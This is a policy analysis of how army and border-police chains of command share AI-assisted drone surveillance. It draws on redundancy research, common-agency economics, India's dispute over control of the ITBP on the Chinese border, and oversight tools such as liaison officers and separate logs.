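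Not everyone thinks the danger is as great as Sagan suggests. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argues that an earlier article in the same journal overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Yellman also distinguishes cascading failures, in which one part's failure causes another's, from failures in which an outside cause affects both parts. On a border, if the army's mistaken label enters the border agency's display, the agency can prevent the cascade by looking at the image before the label. If fog blinds both forces' cameras, the agency needs another kind of sensor. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms and found support for two, including common-mode failure. But the simulation starts from Sagan's hypotheses, so it cannot show how often real guards behave this way.

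Buying a different AI model for each force may not prevent the models from making the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write separate versions of the same program, and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time. Some of this agreement would occur by chance on multiple-choice questions, but the more accurate models also tended to share more errors. These results may not apply to models that label drone video.

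Information from outside the platform is a better source of independence. A border officer could check a flight schedule, call a patrol that can see the man, or ask a village official whose sheep they are. If such checks let the second chain catch 40 per cent of the shared errors in the example, two chains would stop 68 per cent of wrongful engagements instead of 48. The checks take time, so they work better for a man on a ridge than for an incoming drone.

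### One crew with two superiors

Economists study a related problem called common agency, in which one agent (a person or organisation) acts for several others, called principals. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) analyses an agent whose choices affect principals with conflicting aims. The principals can see the result of the agent's actions but not the actions themselves, and each separately offers rewards that depend on that result.

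An army commander and a border chief might both be able to reward the same drone crew with good reports and promotions. The army wants the crew to look for armed groups, and the border agency wants it to look for crossings. Neither can see how carefully the crew searches. Each can cancel the other's reward before adding its own, so the arrangement is stable only when neither wants to change the crew's combined rewards.

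Bernheim and Whinston prove that when two principals reward a crew separately, their combined rewards get the crew to do whatever it does at the lowest possible cost, but the crew will generally do something other than what the principals would have chosen together. The exception is when the principals, working together, could do as well as if they saw everything the crew did. In that case they lose nothing by working separately. A practical lesson, which goes slightly beyond the proof, is that good records of what the crew did may matter more than merging the two commands.

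The result assumes that the principals care only about average gains, not risk, that the crew responds only to the total reward, and that either principal can make the crew refuse the job. A general who fears one terrible mistake does not fit the first assumption. AI systems do not seek promotion, so the model applies to the people who operate and configure them. If those people answer to both forces, they may choose a compromise setting that neither force would have picked.

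Inspectors and committees can also leave the work to each other, even when they want the same thing. Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, considers two legislative bodies that oversee one agency and both want it to perform well. Either can pay for an audit, but both learn the result. Suppose an audit costs 6 and is worth 5 to each body. Their combined benefit of 10 exceeds the cost, but the audit does not happen because neither body will pay 6 for a benefit of 5.

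Gailmard also finds that a more effective audit can make matters worse, because it gives the other body more reason to wait. Publicity has the opposite effect, because a committee that can claim credit for exposing a scandal may take on the audit itself. This may partly explain why the Texas incidents brought many public letters from legislators but apparently no joint inquiry.

### India's dispute over the Chinese border

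The Indo-Tibetan Border Police (ITBP) is the home ministry force that guards the Line of Actual Control, India's disputed 3,488-kilometre frontier with China. The Army wants operational control of the ITBP, and the home ministry has refused for more than a decade. Both sides appeal to the principle of "one border, one force", under which a single force should be responsible for each border. The principle came out of the reviews that followed India's 1999 conflict with Pakistan at Kargil, and The Tribune traces it to the Kargil Review Committee.

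Under the "one border, one force" principle, the ITBP took over guarding the entire Chinese frontier in 2004, but the Army remained responsible for defending it, according to ThePrint's *What does a 'lead role' for ITBP at LAC imply?*. An older home ministry answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, describes the same division. It names the ITBP as the border's lead intelligence agency and states that no other central paramilitary force guards the border, but that the Army is also deployed there.

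The Army's supporters argue that a border where troops confront each other needs one commander. The Border Security Force already serves under the Army on the active part of the Line of Control with Pakistan, and Asia Centre Bangalore finds it shocking that the ITBP does not on the Chinese border. *A Review of Roles ITBP and Indian Coast Guard* (2021) argues that transferring the ITBP to the Army once war came would be too late, because relations with China have settled into "No War No Peace", and calls dual responsibility "a recipe for failure". Kakar, a retired major general, claims in *Why LAC with China can't be allowed to be theatre of turf* (2022) that most patrols are already joint, that the Army usually leads them, and that every committee since Kargil has supported the Army's position. In 2022 an official told ttef.in that the Army considered the ITBP incapable of meeting the challenges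 on the frontier.

India's home ministry has long maintained that the Indo-Tibetan Border Police (ITBP) can manage its duties in peacetime, according to Shiv Nadar University's *India Needs to Rethink its China Strategy at LAC*. When the Army asked for control of the ITBP after a Chinese incursion in 2013, a home ministry official ruled it out, Deccan Herald's *Govt won't hand over ITBP* reported. The Army had wanted the same arrangement as for the Assam Rifles, but the home and defence ministries were already fighting over that force, so the example did little to support the Army's request.

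The home ministry's separate view of the border has been useful at least once. At a conference under its auspices, participants heard that India had lost access to 26 of 65 patrol points in eastern Ladakh, and that the Army was playing it safe. If the Army had commanded every unit on the frontier, it would have had more control over whether such a claim became public. But the ministry had an interest in criticising a rival, so the claim needed checking.

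No public order through October 2026 appears to have given the Army operational control. The New Indian Express' *SSB Director General Sanjay Singhal given additional charge of Indo-Tibetan Border Police* (2026) reports that the home ministry approved the ITBP's interim chief that month. Meanwhile, the outgoing chief confirmed that Indian and Chinese forces were still facing off in Arunachal Pradesh, in the north-east. The Tribune's *India-China face-offs still on in Arunachal* describes ITBP and Army troops deployed at the main flashpoints.

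Drones make the division harder to manage. According to ETV Bharat's *ITBP Has Raised Drone Platoons, Building Bunkers Along LAC* (2026), every ITBP border battalion now has a drone platoon, and the force plans to spend 10 billion rupees on drones and anti-drone systems under a programme the home ministry has approved in principle. An Army commander has no evident right to direct those drones or change their settings, even where Army and ITBP troops are on the same ridge.

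The Army has the better argument where the two countries' forces now face each other. "Peacetime" describes those places poorly, and a shared plan and quick orders could prevent or limit a clash there. Its argument is much weaker for quiet stretches, where border police can handle most problems and soldiers might make a small incident look like a military one. The Army and the ITBP have identified at least 20 places prone to intrusion, according to The Telegraph's *Intel boost on India-China border, Delhi aims to deter fresh PLA transgressions*. The government could transfer control to the Army only at those places, in an order that names the drones and settings covered, and leave command of the rest of the border unchanged.

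### Arrangements in between

Governments can also keep two chains of command and give each some influence over the other, for example through a liaison officer who can stop an action. In NATO air campaigns, each country places an officer called a "red card holder" in the operations centre, who can refuse a mission for that country's aircraft. A CBP liaison officer at a border would need greater power, because the crew they would have to stop from firing would belong to the army rather than to CBP.

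When a liaison officer can stop an action but need not consent to it, the action goes ahead if the officer says nothing. A crew can therefore still defend itself when the liaison post is empty, but an empty post gives no protection against wrongful engagements. In the earlier example, a liaison officer who was as careful as a full second chain but could review only half of the engagements in time would raise the share of wrongful engagements stopped from 80 to 88 per cent, and the share of rightful ones blocked from 10 to 14.5 per cent. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, and each needs live information from their own organisation. A CBP officer beside the laser crew could not have saved the agency's drone without knowing that it was in the air.

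In a 2019 review of US counterdrug task forces, GAO found that coordination, including through ordinary liaison officers, had helped the defence and homeland security departments avoid duplicating each other's work, and that some task forces could not properly measure their own results. GAO did not test a power to stop a weapon, and no study appears to have measured how many mistakes such a power prevents.

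Joint operations centres put both forces in one building or on one display, but they help only if people use them. In 2012 GAO examined the US Coast Guard's centres for sharing information with police and other agencies at ports. Of 233 outside partners with access to the centres' software, about 18 per cent had ever logged in, and about 3 per cent had done so more than five times. GAO found that the Coast Guard had not properly asked its partners what they needed. After rejecting the Army's demand for control, India's government moved an ITBP command to Leh, where the Army corps for Ladakh has its headquarters. Sources told NDTV that this would resolve the coordination problems, but the Army was still asking for control in 2022.

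A government can instead name a lead agency for each area or task, as India did for intelligence on the Chinese border. This settles who decides when there is no time for discussion, but the other agency still needs the lead agency's information. On federal land along the Arizona border, the Border Patrol leads on illegal crossings while other agencies manage the parks and forests. In 2010 GAO found that the agencies had agreements and liaison staff, yet some park and forest officers were not getting the daily threat information they needed to stay safe. A lead agency for a strip of border would similarly have to tell the other force which drones are flying and which settings have changed.

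Separate logs can show what one force's records leave out, although they do not prevent accidents. After an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, investigators compared the control tower's recording with the helicopter's. The tower had told the helicopter crew to pass behind the airliner, but the helicopter's recording suggested that the crew had not heard the words "pass behind the" because someone on board had pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds. From the tower's recording alone, the crew would have appeared to ignore a clear instruction.

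For a shared AI system, each force would need to record what its own sensors detected, what its operators saw and entered, and which messages arrived. Two copies of the platform's log would agree but contain the same errors. Neither force should be able to alter the other's record, and an inspector from either side should be able to compare the two without the other ministry's permission.
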